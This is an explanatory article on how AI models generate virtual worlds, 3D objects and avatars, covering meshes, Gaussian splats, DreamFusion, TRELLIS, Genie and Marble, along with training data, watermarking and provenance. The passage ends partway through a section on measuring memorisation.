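# AI-generated virtual worlds, characters and objects: how they are made, how they are misused and how they can be marked

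## What are AI-generated virtual worlds, characters and objects?

AI-generated virtual worlds, characters and objects are digital places, figures and things that a generative model produces from a written description, some photographs or a video. A generative model is a program that learns patterns from a very large set of examples and produces new material with similar patterns. The best-known ones produce text, pictures, sound and video. Newer ones produce a digital chair that a customer can turn round, a street that a player can walk down, or a face that answers questions.

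Game studios and film-makers are the obvious users. *Marble* (2025), the start-up World Labs' launch post for its world generator of the same name, lists games, film effects, design and robotics as uses. Some early users of Marble reported finishing in minutes work that once took weeks, according to TechTalks' *World Labs lays out its vision for world models*. Developers of robots and self-driving cars want simulated rooms and roads to train their systems in. Google DeepMind suggests on its page *Create your own worlds* that students could explore ancient Rome. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), through which four UK regulators coordinate their work, adds virtual copies of products for prototyping and lifelike avatars for entertainment, work and grief counselling in *The Future of Synthetic Media* (2024). Most of these lists come from companies that sell the tools, or from interviews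 about what might happen, so they are better evidence of what people hope to do than of how many already do it.

The owner of an imaginary furniture shop photographs the front of a new oak armchair, and a model turns that one picture into a 3D chair that customers can rotate on the shop's website. The photograph doesn't show the back of the chair, so the model invents it. The owner then takes thirty photographs of the showroom, and another model uses them to build a virtual room that customers can walk through on a screen. On the home page, a talking avatar with the owner's face and voice greets visitors and answers questions about delivery with replies composed by an AI system.

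The shop has done nothing dishonest, but a customer might still want to know which parts came from a camera. World Labs is careful to claim only that a world Marble generates from photographs of a real place has "elements of the real-world space", not that it is a copy. When TechTalks gave Marble a single picture of an office, the model added tables and conference rooms outside the frame.

### Worlds and objects that exist as files

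The shop's chair is an asset, meaning a digital object, character or scene stored in a file that other software can open and reuse. These files can describe a shape in several ways, and the choice affects what people can do with the asset later.

The standard way to represent a 3D object is a mesh. *3D Shape Generation* (Caytuiro and Sipiran, 2025) defines a mesh as a set of points in space, called vertices, together with the edges and flat faces (usually triangles) that join them. A cube needs eight vertices and twelve triangles, two for each side, while a convincing armchair needs many thousands. *Recent Advances and Trends in Learning-based 3D Representations* (Schockaert, Laga and colleagues, 2026) notes that game engines, animation software and physics simulators are all built to use meshes, which is why generators still offer them even when they use another representation internally.

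A mesh alone is a bare shape. Its colour usually comes from a texture, a flat image that software wraps around the surface like a printed label around a tin. The file stores a matching spot on the image for every vertex. To colour a point inside a triangle, the software takes a weighted average of the three corners' spots and looks up the colour there. Alternatively, the file can store a colour at each vertex, and the software blends between them. World Labs offers both options for its Marble worlds. One export has about 600,000 triangles and a texture, and another has about a million triangles with coloured vertices. A third, much coarser mesh of 100,000 to 200,000 triangles is used only for physics, for example to stop a visitor from walking through a table.

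A point cloud is an unordered set of points, each with a position and perhaps a colour. Laser scanners and depth cameras produce point clouds directly. No triangles join the points, so a point cloud has no surface, and a viewer who moves in close sees gaps.

Gaussian splats fill those gaps by replacing each point with a soft, semi-transparent blob. According to *Reconstructing 4D Spatial Intelligence* (2025), each blob stores a position, an opacity, a small matrix that sets its size, stretch and direction, and a set of numbers that make its colour change with the viewing angle, so a polished tabletop can gleam as the viewer walks past. A Marble world in this format contains about two million splats. World Labs calls it the highest-fidelity version of its worlds, and it is the natural format for the shop's showroom. However, the file has no surfaces and, in its basic form, no list of objects,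 so a sofa in the showroom is only a region where many of the blobs are brown.

None of these files is a picture. Rendering is the step that computes the flat image a viewer sees, given the asset and the position of a virtual camera. For splats, the software works through the blobs along each line of sight, from nearest to farthest, and adds up their colours:

$$C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i} (1-\alpha_j)$$

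Here $c_i$ is the colour of blob $i$ and $\alpha_i$ is its opacity at that spot. Suppose a red blob with opacity 0.6 sits in front of a blue one with opacity 0.5. Red contributes 0.6 of the final colour. Blue contributes half of the remaining 0.4, which is 0.2, and the last 0.2 comes from whatever lies behind. Moving the camera changes every sum, so one file can yield an unlimited number of pictures.

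### Worlds that exist only while someone plays

A streamed world has no 3D file behind it. The user describes a place, a model generates the first picture, and from then on the model generates the next picture in response to whatever the user does, many times a second. Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Interactive Video World Modeling*, a survey of the field, write a single step like this:

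$$o_{t+1} \sim p_\phi(o_{t+1} \mid H_t, a_t, c_t)$$

The next frame is $o_{t+1}$, the user's latest action is $a_t$, and $c_t$ is any extra instruction, such as a request for rain. $H_t$ is the history of frames, actions and instructions so far. The symbol $\sim$ means that the model picks the frame at random from a range of likely ones, so two people who start in the same place and press the same keys may see different worlds.

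Google DeepMind's Genie models are the best-known example. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) reported that the model ran at 24 frames a second and had a visual memory of about one minute. The newer Genie 4 adds sound and characters that talk and react. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) gives its limit for a consistent scene as two minutes, double that of Genie 3. That comparison fits Genie 3's one-minute memory, but Google also described Genie 3 worlds as largely consistent for "several minutes", so the figures depend on what is measured. *Genie 4 is now available* (Rivas and Kumar, 2026) announced on 18 November 2026 that eligible subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan could use the model.

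An ordinary video game runs on a game engine, software that stores the position and condition of everything in the game. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) uses the example of a locked door. When the player walks away and comes back, the engine looks up whether the door is locked, whereas a streamed world has to generate the door again. Viewers of Google's Genie 4 footage spotted a castle tower that changed from square to round, and a motorcyclist who acquired a helmet halfway through a ride although the prompt specified none. These casual observations of a few clips don't show how often such errors occur, but Google acknowledges that details can drift.

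File-based worlds have the opposite weakness. According to the review of earlier work in *Streaming-AAA* (2026), most are static and give a visitor little to act on.

Some systems produce content that is partly a 3D asset and partly a generated video. In *Matrix-Game 4.0* (2026), conventional game code applies the rules and draws a blocky version of each scene, which a neural network then turns into a detailed picture. Marble can similarly alter a finished video, adding chimney smoke or moving flames that are not in the 3D scene.

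A user can record a session in a streamed world, but the recording is an ordinary flat video, and the world is not saved.

These generators are called "world models", a term whose second meaning causes some confusion. Liu and colleagues trace the idea to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in the mid-twentieth century that minds carry an inner model of their surroundings. Many AI researchers still use the term for a robot's or agent's internal predictions, which need not include pictures. In the context of virtual worlds, a world model is a model that generates an environment people can move through or act in, whether or not it produces a file.

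### Diffusion and autoregression

Two techniques produce most of this content. One is the diffusion model. During training, developers take real examples, such as pictures of chairs, and add random noise in steps until nothing recognisable remains, and a neural network learns to remove it. To generate a new chair, the software starts from pure noise and applies the network repeatedly, guided each time by the user's text. The whole picture sharpens together, from rough outline to detail. The same procedure works on 3D shapes and on video, where the usual models denoise all the frames of a clip at once. An early frame can then depend on a later one, which works for a finished clip but not for a game, where later frames depend on keys the player has not yet pressed.

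An autoregressive model generates one piece at a time and bases each piece on the ones before it. Chatbots produce text this way. In symbols, the model splits the probability of a whole sequence into a chain of smaller predictions:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2 \mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n \mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

The pieces can be the frames of a streamed world, the triangles of a mesh or, in *GaussianGPT* (2026), the splats that make up an object or a whole scene. The method suits interaction because a new key press can affect the next piece. But the model also builds on its own past output, so a small mistake in one frame carries into the next. According to Parker-Holder and Fruchter, this build-up of errors makes a streamed world harder to generate than a complete video. Many recent systems combine autoregression with diffusion. Matrix-Game 2.0 and 3.0, the predecessors of *Matrix-Game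 4.0*, generate frames autoregressively, producing each one with a few diffusion steps.

### Three kinds of character

An avatar is a digital figure with a face or body, and a person, a recording or an AI system can control it. Whom the avatar depicts matters more for questions of harm and consent than how it moves.

The shop owner's avatar is a digital replica, meaning its face and voice resemble a particular living person. The owner can agree to the replica or object to it, and viewers may hold the owner responsible for what it says. An AI system writes the avatar's words, so customers hear the owner's voice make statements that the owner may never have seen.

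Suppose the shop also wants a young couple to recommend the armchair, and generates two people who look entirely real but have never existed. This doesn't use anyone's likeness, unless a face happens to match a real person's, but viewers may mistake the invented customers for real ones. The DRCF lists false endorsements among the ways synthetic media could mislead consumers.

An AI system can also supply a game character's speech. It writes the lines during play, so no writer has checked them beforehand. The character itself may be a dragon, or a blacksmith whom an artist modelled by hand years ago, and no player mistakes it for a real person.

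The kinds can overlap. If a game gives its blacksmith the face of a famous actor, the blacksmith is also a digital replica.

The people the DRCF interviewed disagreed about what "deepfake" means. Some thought that a deepfake must recreate a real person, while others would include a fabricated scene from a war zone with nobody recognisable in it. The broader sense is more useful for virtual worlds. It covers any AI-made or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real or plausible people, places, things or events and falsely appears authentic. In this sense, a video tour of a workshop that the furniture shop does not have could be a deepfake, even if no people appear in it.

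### Provenance, marks and labels

Provenance is the record of where a piece of content came from and how it has changed since. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from the US standards agency NIST, describes two ways to keep that record. A watermark puts information into the content, for instance through tiny changes to the pixels. Metadata is stored in fields separate from the content, and a cryptographic signature on it lets software detect later tampering. Both methods can record that a picture came from a camera or that it came from an AI model.

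A mark, such as a watermark or signed metadata, is a sign that a machine can read, while a label is a notice that a person can see or hear. According to Gangwar, Google puts its SynthID watermark on everything Genie 4 generates. This watermark is a mark because it is invisible to players and can only be found with a detector. A line under the shop's armchair that reads "computer-generated image" is a label. NIST also counts visible stamps, such as those on stock photographs, as watermarks. It would therefore call a visible "AI" stamp across a picture a watermark, although the stamp serves as a label because people can see it.

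A mark helps the public only once an app or website checks for it and tells people the result, and anyone can crop a label out of a picture. NIST warns that even an intact record can create false confidence, because a genuine picture with perfect provenance can still mislead when someone presents it out of context.

NIST wrote its guidance mainly about images, video, audio and text, and the DRCF's definition of synthetic media covers the same four. A 3D model of a chair becomes an image or video only when software renders it. If the shop signs the metadata in the chair's file, the signature covers the file but not the pictures that the customer's browser computes from it, dozens every second. Those pictures carry no metadata unless the viewing software adds some. The owner's avatar reaches customers as ordinary video and sound, so the existing methods fit it much better.

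## How does a model generate an object, a scene or a playable world?

Image generators learn from billions of captioned pictures. Captioned 3D objects are far scarcer, so researchers have developed 3D generation largely by finding ways around that shortage. Some took a trained image model and used it to correct a 3D shape until the shape looked right from every side. Others gathered as many 3D objects as they could and trained models to produce new ones directly. The developers of streamed worlds trained on video, which is plentiful, and did not use a 3D shape.

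### Correcting a shape with an image model

*DreamFusion* (Poole, Jain and colleagues, 2022) turned text into 3D objects without any 3D training data. It used Imagen, a Google text-to-image diffusion model, unmodified. It represented each object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a small neural network that takes a position in space and outputs the density and colour of the material there. To render a NeRF, software follows a line from the camera through each pixel, runs the network at points along the line, and blends the colours by nearly the same rule as for splats. A new NeRF starts with random numbers in its network, so its first pictures show nothing recognisable.

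Given a prompt such as "a peacock on a surfboard", the software repeats four steps:

1. It picks a random camera position, anywhere from slightly below the object to directly overhead, and a random light.
2. It renders the NeRF from that position as a tiny picture, 64 pixels by 64.
3. It adds random noise to the picture and runs Imagen, with the prompt, to predict what noise it added.
4. It compares the prediction with the real noise and adjusts the NeRF accordingly.

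The comparison works as a correction because Imagen learned to separate noise from pictures that match their captions. If the render doesn't yet look like a peacock, Imagen's prediction is off in a consistent direction, and that direction shows how the picture should change. Poole and colleagues call the method score distillation sampling. The formula for the change is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{SDS} = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\left[\,w(t)\,\big(\hat\epsilon_\phi(z_t; y, t) - \epsilon\big)\,\frac{\partial x}{\partial \theta}\right], \qquad z_t = a_t x + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

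$\theta$ stands for all the numbers in the NeRF, $x$ is the rendered picture, $\epsilon$ is the added noise and $z_t$ is the noisy picture. The numbers $a_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much of the picture and how much noise go into the mix at noise level $t$. $\hat\epsilon_\phi$ is Imagen's prediction given the prompt $y$, and $w(t)$ is a weight that depends on $t$. $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over many noise levels and samples of noise. The last factor, $\partial x/\partial\theta$, is how much each pixel would change if each number in the NeRF changed, and it converts the correction to the flat picture into a correction to the 3D shape.

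Suppose a pixel has brightness 0.5, with $a_t = 0.8$, $\sigma_t = 0.6$ and a noise value of 1. The noisy pixel is $0.8 \times 0.5 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.0$. If Imagen predicts a noise value of 1.2, removing that noise would leave $(1.0 - 0.6 \times 1.2)/0.8 = 0.35$, so the pixel is darker in Imagen's estimate of a matching picture. The predicted noise exceeds the added noise by $1.2 - 1 = 0.2$, and the update changes the brightness in the opposite direction, so the pixel gets darker.

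The formula deliberately omits a term for how Imagen's own prediction changes with its input, which a strict derivation would include. Poole and colleagues found that this term took a lot of computation and was unreliable at low noise levels, and that dropping it worked. They then proved that the shortened formula is still the gradient of a sensible measure, a weighted distance between the noisy renders and the pictures Imagen is likely to generate.

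That distance rewards a shape that Imagen rates as very likely, even if it doesn't cover the whole range of possibilities. Poole and colleagues suspect that this is why different random starts gave them nearly the same object each time. The objects also tended to be too smooth and too strongly coloured. Each one took 15,000 rounds of the loop, about an hour and a half on a machine with four of Google's AI chips.

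A harder problem is that many 3D shapes can produce the same flat picture. An early version of the system gave a bulldog in a pirate hat several faces, since Imagen tends to generate a bulldog's face whichever side the camera is on. Poole and colleagues reduced this by adding words such as "back view" to the prompt to match the camera's position. Another failure was a flat surface with a squirrel painted on it, which looks fine from the front. To prevent that, they sometimes replaced the colours with white during training, so that the object could match the prompt only through its shape.

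DreamFusion's evaluation shows that a generated object can look right in a picture but have a poor shape. The paper used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a caption, and counted how often it picked the right caption for a render over a set of wrong ones. Across 153 prompts, CLIP picked correctly for 75.1% of DreamFusion's coloured renders, compared with 77.1% for real photographs. Without colour, DreamFusion's score fell to 42.5%. The paper's reimplementation of an older method, Dream Fields, scored 78.6% in colour and 1.3% without it. Dream Fields uses CLIP in training, which inflates its colour score, but the 1.3% means that its objects had hardly any recognisable shape.

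Researchers kept using score distillation after they moved from NeRFs to other 3D representations. *Text-to-3D using Gaussian Splatting* (2023) applied it to splats and added a second diffusion model, which works on 3D data, to keep the shape consistent. *Harnessing the Power of Training-Free Techniques in Text-to-2D Generation for Text-to-3D Generation* (2025), which also builds on the method, notes that the image model and the type of 3D representation can both be swapped. The process is still slow because the software has to optimise every new object from scratch.

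### Generating the shape directly

Poole and colleagues suggested that stronger built-in knowledge of 3D shapes might help with their task. Collections of several hundred thousand 3D objects have since made it possible to give models that knowledge, and a model trained on them can generate a new object in seconds.

Raw 3D files are hard to train on because one chair may have 5,000 triangles and another 50,000, in no particular order. A regular grid of small cells would give every object the same format, but a grid with 256 cells on each side has nearly 17 million cells, most of them empty. Developers therefore train two networks first. An encoder compresses each object into a much shorter list of numbers, called a latent code, and a decoder rebuilds the object from the code. Once the decoder's copies are close enough to the originals, developers train a diffusion model on the codes alone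 to generate new ones.

Many current systems use a form of diffusion known as rectified flow. During training, the software mixes a real code $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line, and a network learns the direction of the line:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\epsilon, \qquad v = \epsilon - z_0$$

Suppose one number in a real code is 2 and the noise is −1. Halfway from the code to the noise, at $t = 0.5$, the mixture is 0.5, and the direction is $-1 - 2 = -3$. Going back by half of that difference gives $0.5 - 0.5 \times (-3) = 2$, the original value. To generate a new object, the software starts from pure noise, with no original to recover, and takes a few dozen small steps in the directions the network predicts. A photograph or a text prompt goes into the network at every step and steers the result.

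TRELLIS, a system that Microsoft researchers published in 2024, represents an object on a grid of 64 cells a side, or 262,144 cells in all. It keeps only the cells that the object's surface passes through, typically about 20,000, and each of these carries eight numbers that describe the local shape and colour. To generate an object, one model first decides which cells are occupied, which gives the rough outline, and another then fills in the eight numbers for each occupied cell. Separate decoders can turn the result into splats, a radiance field or a mesh, so the same generated object can be used as a mesh in a game and as splats on a web page.

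Tencent's Hunyuan3D 2.0 (2025) generates shape and colour separately. Its decoder outputs a signed distance, which is the distance from a point to the surface, with a sign that shows which side the point is on. For a ball of radius $r$ centred at the origin, the signed distance at point $p$ is $|p| - r$, which is negative inside, positive outside and zero on the surface. Software evaluates the decoder at many points and builds a mesh of triangles wherever the sign changes. A second diffusion model then generates pictures of the bare mesh from several sides, and software projects them onto the surface to make a texture.

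For the furniture shop, the photograph of the armchair's front guides every step of generation, and the model fills in the back using what it learned from other chairs. Running it again with different noise may produce a different back. The finished file does not show which half came from the photograph and which half the model made up.

### What a splat contains

TRELLIS can output splats, and splats are also the main product of scene generators, so it helps to know exactly what a splat is. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, introduced the version now in general use. Each blob has these numbers:

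| Property | Count | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Position | 3 | places the centre of the blob |
| Scale | 3 | sets its size along three axes |
| Rotation | 4 | turns those axes |
| Opacity | 1 | sets how much light the centre blocks |
| Colour | 48 | sets the base colour and how it shifts with viewing angle |

That makes 59 numbers per blob. A full Marble world has two million blobs, so storing every number in full, at four bytes each, would take about 470 megabytes. Compressed formats and lighter versions are therefore useful.

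The blob fades out from its centre. At an offset $d$ from the centre, its opacity is

$$\alpha(d) = \alpha_0\, e^{-\frac{1}{2} d^{T}\Sigma^{-1} d}, \qquad \Sigma = R\,S\,S^{T}R^{T}$$

where $\alpha_0$ is the stored opacity, $S$ holds the three scales and $R$ is the rotation. One scale-length from the centre, the opacity has dropped to about 61% of its peak, and at two it is about 14%. Kerbl and colleagues store scale and rotation separately for a practical reason. Training nudges the numbers thousands of times, and nudging the matrix $\Sigma$ directly could easily produce one that doesn't correspond to any real blob.

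For any pixel, the rendering rule $C = \sum_i c_i\,\alpha_i \prod_{j<i}(1-\alpha_j)$ gives each blob a weight, which is its own opacity times the share of light that the blobs in front let through. With three blobs of opacity 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 at that pixel, the weights are:

- front blob: $0.6$
- middle blob: $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$
- back blob: $0.9 \times 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.18$

The last 0.02 comes from the background. The back blob is the most opaque of the three and still counts least.

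The weights also control learning. If the pixel is too red, training corrects each blob's colour in proportion to its weight, so the front blob changes more than three times as much as the back one. A blob behind an opaque wall has a weight near zero and hardly changes. Its numbers could be almost anything without affecting the pictures, unless another camera has a view behind the wall.

Kerbl and colleagues' method fits blobs to photographs of a real scene rather than generating a new one. Ordinary photo-matching software works out where each camera stood and produces a sparse set of points, each of which becomes a blob. The program renders the scene from one of the camera positions, compares the result with the real photograph, adjusts all the blobs and repeats. Every hundred rounds, it adds detail where it is still moving blobs to correct errors, copying small blobs that have too much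 area to cover and splitting large ones that blur fine detail. It also deletes nearly transparent blobs.

On 13 real scenes, the results looked about as good as those of the best NeRF method of the time. That method trained for 48 hours and took around ten seconds to render each picture. The splats trained in about 27 to 42 minutes, depending on the dataset, and rendered at more than 130 pictures a second. That speed lets a web page show a splat scene live, as the furniture shop's showroom does.

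### Marble and Atlas

Fitting splats takes many photographs of a real place. A scene generator works from one photograph or a sentence, so it has to generate the missing views.

Marble, from World Labs, can generate a world from a single text prompt or image. According to *Generated, Editable Virtual Spaces*, users can also supply several images and mark which belongs at the front, back, left or right, or upload a short video, a 360-degree panorama or a 3D model. An editor called Chisel lets them block out a room with plain shapes and then describe its style in words. *World Labs Formally Launches Marble, A Generative World Model* gives the example of roughing out walls and floors and labelling a surface "glass". Users can also extend a world past its edge or join several worlds together. Since January 2026, other companies' software has been able to request worlds automatically, as World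 Labs' *Announcing the World API* (2026) explains. A visitor may therefore walk through a Marble world on a site with no obvious connection to World Labs.

Marble exports splats, meshes or video. The splats contain either two million or 500,000 blobs and come as .ply or compressed .spz files. The meshes come as .glb files, a common 3D format, according to skills.sh's *world labs export*. This unofficial guide recommends the lighter splats for the web and virtual-reality headsets.

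World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) introduced a newer model that the company plans to put inside future versions of Marble. World Labs announced Atlas on 1 September and released it on 12 November. Atlas combines autoregression with diffusion, building its output one item at a time and making each item by removing noise. The items can be text, images, camera positions or depth maps, which record the distance to whatever each pixel shows.

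Every image in Atlas's working context has a camera position attached. When a user asks for a view of a room from the doorway, Atlas generates it from all the images so far and their camera positions.

Atlas uses the depth maps to turn pictures into a 3D scene. If a pixel lies 200 pixels to the right of the centre of the image, the virtual lens has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and the depth map gives a distance of 5 metres, the point in the room is $200 \times 5 / 1000 = 1$ metre to the right of the camera's axis. Repeating this calculation for every pixel of every view gives a point cloud. Atlas then fills the gaps and converts the cloud to splats.

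How much of such a scene matches the real place depends on how many photographs the model is given. In a World Labs demonstration with a house, a cottage and a garden, Atlas reproduced the garden from one photograph of it and generated everything else. With a second photograph it also reproduced the cottage, and with a third, the main house. Atlas can use more than a hundred images at once.

The company reported that, on seven datasets of real and simulated scenes, Atlas placed points with an average error of about 2.5% of their distance, against 2.9% for the best of five specialist systems. The lead varied a lot between datasets, and on KITTI, a set of street scenes recorded from a car, the two best systems were practically level. The test covers only points that appear in the input photographs. It doesn't measure accuracy on unseen parts, such as the back of the sofa, because there is no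 correct answer to compare with.

In another test, human raters compared how well Atlas and five other models followed a planned camera path. Between 75% and 94% of them chose Atlas, depending on the other model. Atlas received the path as exact coordinates, but the other models can't take camera positions directly, so World Labs described the path to them in words. World Labs admits that better prompts might have helped them. The test is good evidence that coordinates steer a camera better than words do, but weaker evidence about which model is better overall.

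### Generating a world one frame at a time

A streamed world needs a model that has learned how actions change a picture, but a recording of a game shows the character jump without showing which button the player pressed. Google DeepMind's first Genie, from early 2024, inferred the actions itself. It learned from video without action labels or a game engine, according to gen-ai.news' *Genie 4* (2026).

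The original Genie had three parts. One of them, the video tokeniser, turned each frame into a grid of codes from a fixed list of 1,024, much as a mosaic-maker copies a photograph with a limited set of tiles. Each frame became a short sequence of whole numbers, a convenient form for a network to predict.

The latent action model learned the controls. One network received a frame and the frame after it, and described the change with one of eight codes. Another network predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and the code. Each code carried only three bits of information, far too little to describe a picture. The two networks could do well only if the code captured the most important information missing from the earlier frames, which in a video of a platform game is usually what the player did. With enough video, and without anyone naming the codes, one came to mean something like "move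 right" and another "jump".

The dynamics model predicted the codes for the next frame from the codes for the frames so far and the latest action, and the tokeniser's decoder turned the predicted codes into a picture. The network that inferred actions from video was no longer needed at this stage, because the player chose each action by pressing one of eight keys. The process repeated with each key press. Players had to find out by trial and error what each key did.

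Genie was closer to a proof of concept than a game, producing about one small frame a second and keeping only 16 frames in memory. Genie 2, released later in 2024, generated 3D-looking scenes at 360p, but not in real time. Reports differ on how long those scenes could last. TechRepublic's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 Simulates 3D Worlds for AI Training* gives 20 seconds, while Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state of its simulated worlds* gives a theoretical maximum of 60 seconds, with errors often appearing much earlier.

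Genie 3, announced in August 2025, was the first Genie model that people could play in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give its resolution as 720p. It runs at 24 frames a second, which leaves about 42 milliseconds to generate each frame, and its one-minute memory covers roughly 1,440 frames. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent* describes a demonstration in which the trees beside an ancient gate were still in place after 20 and 40 seconds of camera movement. Google has said much less about how Genie 3 works than it did about the first Genie.

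Users can also type instructions during a session, for example to change the weather. Google calls these "promptable world events". The model takes the instructions as input alongside the key presses, so changing the weather doesn't require a preset button.

Three time limits are easy to confuse. Memory is how far back the model can look. Consistency is how long a scene holds together before errors show, which Google put at a few minutes for Genie 3. The session limit is how long a product lets someone play. Project Genie, the Google website where subscribers use these models, capped Genie 3 sessions at one minute, well short of what the model could do.

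Google announced Genie 4 in late October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* says it draws on the company's Gemini models. Gemini Omni ties the simulation to how things look and behave in reality, and others do the reasoning that helps keep a world coherent as events unfold. The player can now add characters or move the camera by typing. Developers can get 720p worlds through Google's programming interface, according to gen-ai.news' *Google Opens Genie 4 World Model to Developers via Gemini API* (2026), so other companies can now include Genie worlds in their games and apps.

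The session limit for Genie 4 is uncertain. gen-ai.news' *Google's next Genie AI model generates more realistic experiences* (2026) reported a maximum of about two minutes, but Google DeepMind's page for the model gives "around a minute of continuous interaction". The company's page is the better source for what users will get, though the two figures may describe different versions of the product.

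Google DeepMind also lists the model's remaining limitations. The drift in details becomes more noticeable as a session gets longer, or after several complicated edits. The model performs poorly when several characters act independently, and it can't reproduce real places perfectly. Readable text often appears only if the user included it in the opening description. A shop sign in a Genie street is therefore likely to be gibberish if the description didn't include its wording, and so is a notice added later.

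World Labs also has a streamed product. Its *RTFM* (2025) presented a model that ran on a single high-end Nvidia chip and generated each frame from earlier frames, without any 3D shapes. The company said that its worlds would persist however long a user explored. *Frameboy* (2026) works similarly, using a faster version of Atlas. The user steers a camera in the browser, and World Labs' servers send back up to 15 frames a second. Genie 4's world has events and characters, while Frameboy is mostly for looking around a place.

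### What is left when the model has finished

| System | What the user can keep |
|---|---|
| DreamFusion | a NeRF, which software can convert to a mesh |
| TRELLIS | splats, a radiance field or a mesh |
| Hunyuan3D 2.0 | a mesh with a texture |
| Marble | splats, meshes or video |
| Atlas | images, video of up to a minute, point clouds or splats |
| Frameboy | frames |
| Genie 4 | frames and sound |

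When a model outputs a file, the company that runs the model loses control of that file once someone downloads it. Other people can then edit it or convert it to another type before their own software computes pictures from it. For example, World Labs offers a tool that converts splats into meshes for games, and the conversion discards the blobs. The triangles in a mesh don't have the 48 colour numbers that each blob has, so a signal hidden in those numbers would survive only if it carried over in another form.

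When a world is streamed, the company's servers compute every frame and can watermark each one before sending it. Existing video watermarking methods also suit any recording a user makes. Speed is the difficulty, because at 24 frames a second the servers have only 42 milliseconds to both generate and watermark each frame.

Atlas can both send frames to a browser through Frameboy and export the scene as splats, so knowing which model made a world isn't enough to know what kind of mark it could carry.

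## What existing data do these models use, and can it reappear in the output?

When a model invents the back of the furniture shop's armchair, it relies on the chairs in its training data. People designed or scanned those chairs, and the researchers who assembled the largest public collection of 3D objects did not notify them. How much this matters to the designers depends partly on whether a model can reproduce a particular chair, which researchers can test.

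### Collections of 3D files

For years the standard collection was ShapeNet, from which researchers typically used about 51,000 objects. Objaverse, released in 2022, contained 800,000 objects from Sketchfab, a site where people publish 3D models. *Objaverse-XL* (Deitke, Liu and colleagues, 2023) expanded it to 10.2 million objects by adding four more sources.

| Source | Objects | Licence |
|---|---|---|
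| GitHub, a site for software projects | 5.5 million | varies from file to file |
| Thingiverse, a site for 3D-printing designs | 3.5 million | mostly Creative Commons |
| Sketchfab | 800,000 | Creative Commons |
| Polycam, a 3D-scanning app | 71,000 | Creative Commons, credit required |
| Smithsonian Institution | 2,400 | public domain |

A Creative Commons licence lets anyone reuse a work on conditions its creator chooses, such as giving credit. Anyone can download a public file from GitHub, but a file without a licence is still under copyright. Deitke and colleagues put the collection as a whole under an open licence, but each object keeps its own licence. They leave users to work out which uses each licence allows, and a company that trains on the full set would have millions of licences to check.

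The collection also includes some scans of people. Face-detection software found faces in about 266,000 objects. Most were dolls, sculptures and cartoon characters, but Deitke and colleagues accept that someone could recognise a scanned person.

Developers want all this material because models improve with more of it. Deitke and colleagues trained a model to take one picture of an object and generate the view from another angle. Its results kept improving as they increased the training set from a thousand objects to ten million.

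### Video of people playing games

Developers of streamed worlds disclose much less. Google DeepMind (2024) described the training data for Genie 2 only as a large-scale video dataset. Oasis, a playable imitation of Minecraft, learned from millions of hours of people playing the real game, according to Science News Explores' *AI, make me a video game*. Google told Jay Peters, a reporter at The Verge, that it trained Project Genie "primarily on publicly available data from the web". Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026), which quotes Peters, takes this to mean YouTube footage, mostly used without permission. That is plausible, since Google owns YouTube, but the quoted statement doesn't name the site.

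Game footage is useful for training because it shows actions and their consequences, such as a jump followed by a landing. It also shows the game's characters and artwork, so a model can't learn from the actions without also learning from this material. The person who uploads the footage usually doesn't own the characters or artwork, so their permission wouldn't settle the game company's rights.

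### Photographs supplied by the user

Some of the data used to generate a scene comes from the user and plays no part in training. The furniture shop's owner supplies thirty showroom photographs for a single generation and wants the result to look like the showroom, so a close copy of them is not a fault, as a close copy of a training example would be. If the owner uploads a picture of a rival's designer chair, the model will reproduce the design as well as it can, even if no such chair was in its training data.

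People can generate a virtual world from photographs of a place they have no connection with. Since May 2026, Project Genie users have been able to start a world from Google's Street View pictures, as Rivas, Herbert and Segaran announced in *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (2026). The user picks a spot in the US, describes a character and can add a style such as "Stone Age", according to Android Authority. The Street View archive contains 280 billion images taken over 20 years, according to The Next Web's *Google DeepMind plugs Street View into its world model*. Residents of a street in the archive may not know that someone is walking through a generated version of it.

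*Walking Around Inside a Photograph with Google DeepMind Genie 3* (2026), from Starling Lab, a Stanford and University of Southern California project, describes giving Project Genie a Dorothea Lange photograph of migrant workers in the 1930s. When the writer turned round in the scene, Genie showed a dusty landscape that Lange never photographed. The scene was convincing for about thirty seconds before it began to degrade, and nothing on the screen distinguished Lange's picture from the invented surroundings. Apple's SHARP, which also turns one photograph into a 3D scene, adds depth to what the photograph shows but doesn't extend far past its edges.

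The invented surroundings had to come from what the model learned in training, so that is where unintended copying could occur.

### How researchers measure copying

In *Memorization in 3D Shape Generation* (2025), Pu, Zeng and colleagues first compared seven ways to measure how alike two shapes are. They took 133 chairs, cars, aeroplanes and tables from generators that tended to copy training shapes, used each method to find the nearest training shape for each object, and checked the matches by eye. The most accurate was Light Field Distance, a method from 2003 in which software draws each object's silhouette from ten directions, converts the silhouettes into lists of numbers and adds up the differences between the two objects' lists.

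Many chairs look alike without being copies, so a small distance between two shapes doesn't prove copying. Pu and colleagues therefore used real shapes from outside the training set as a comparison group. They measured the distance from each generated shape and each comparison shape to its nearest training shape. If the generated shapes are usually closer, the model is probably copying.

They turned the comparison into a score with a standard statistical test, the Mann-Whitney test:

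$$Z_U = \frac{U - mn/2}{\sqrt{mn(m+n+1)/12}}$$

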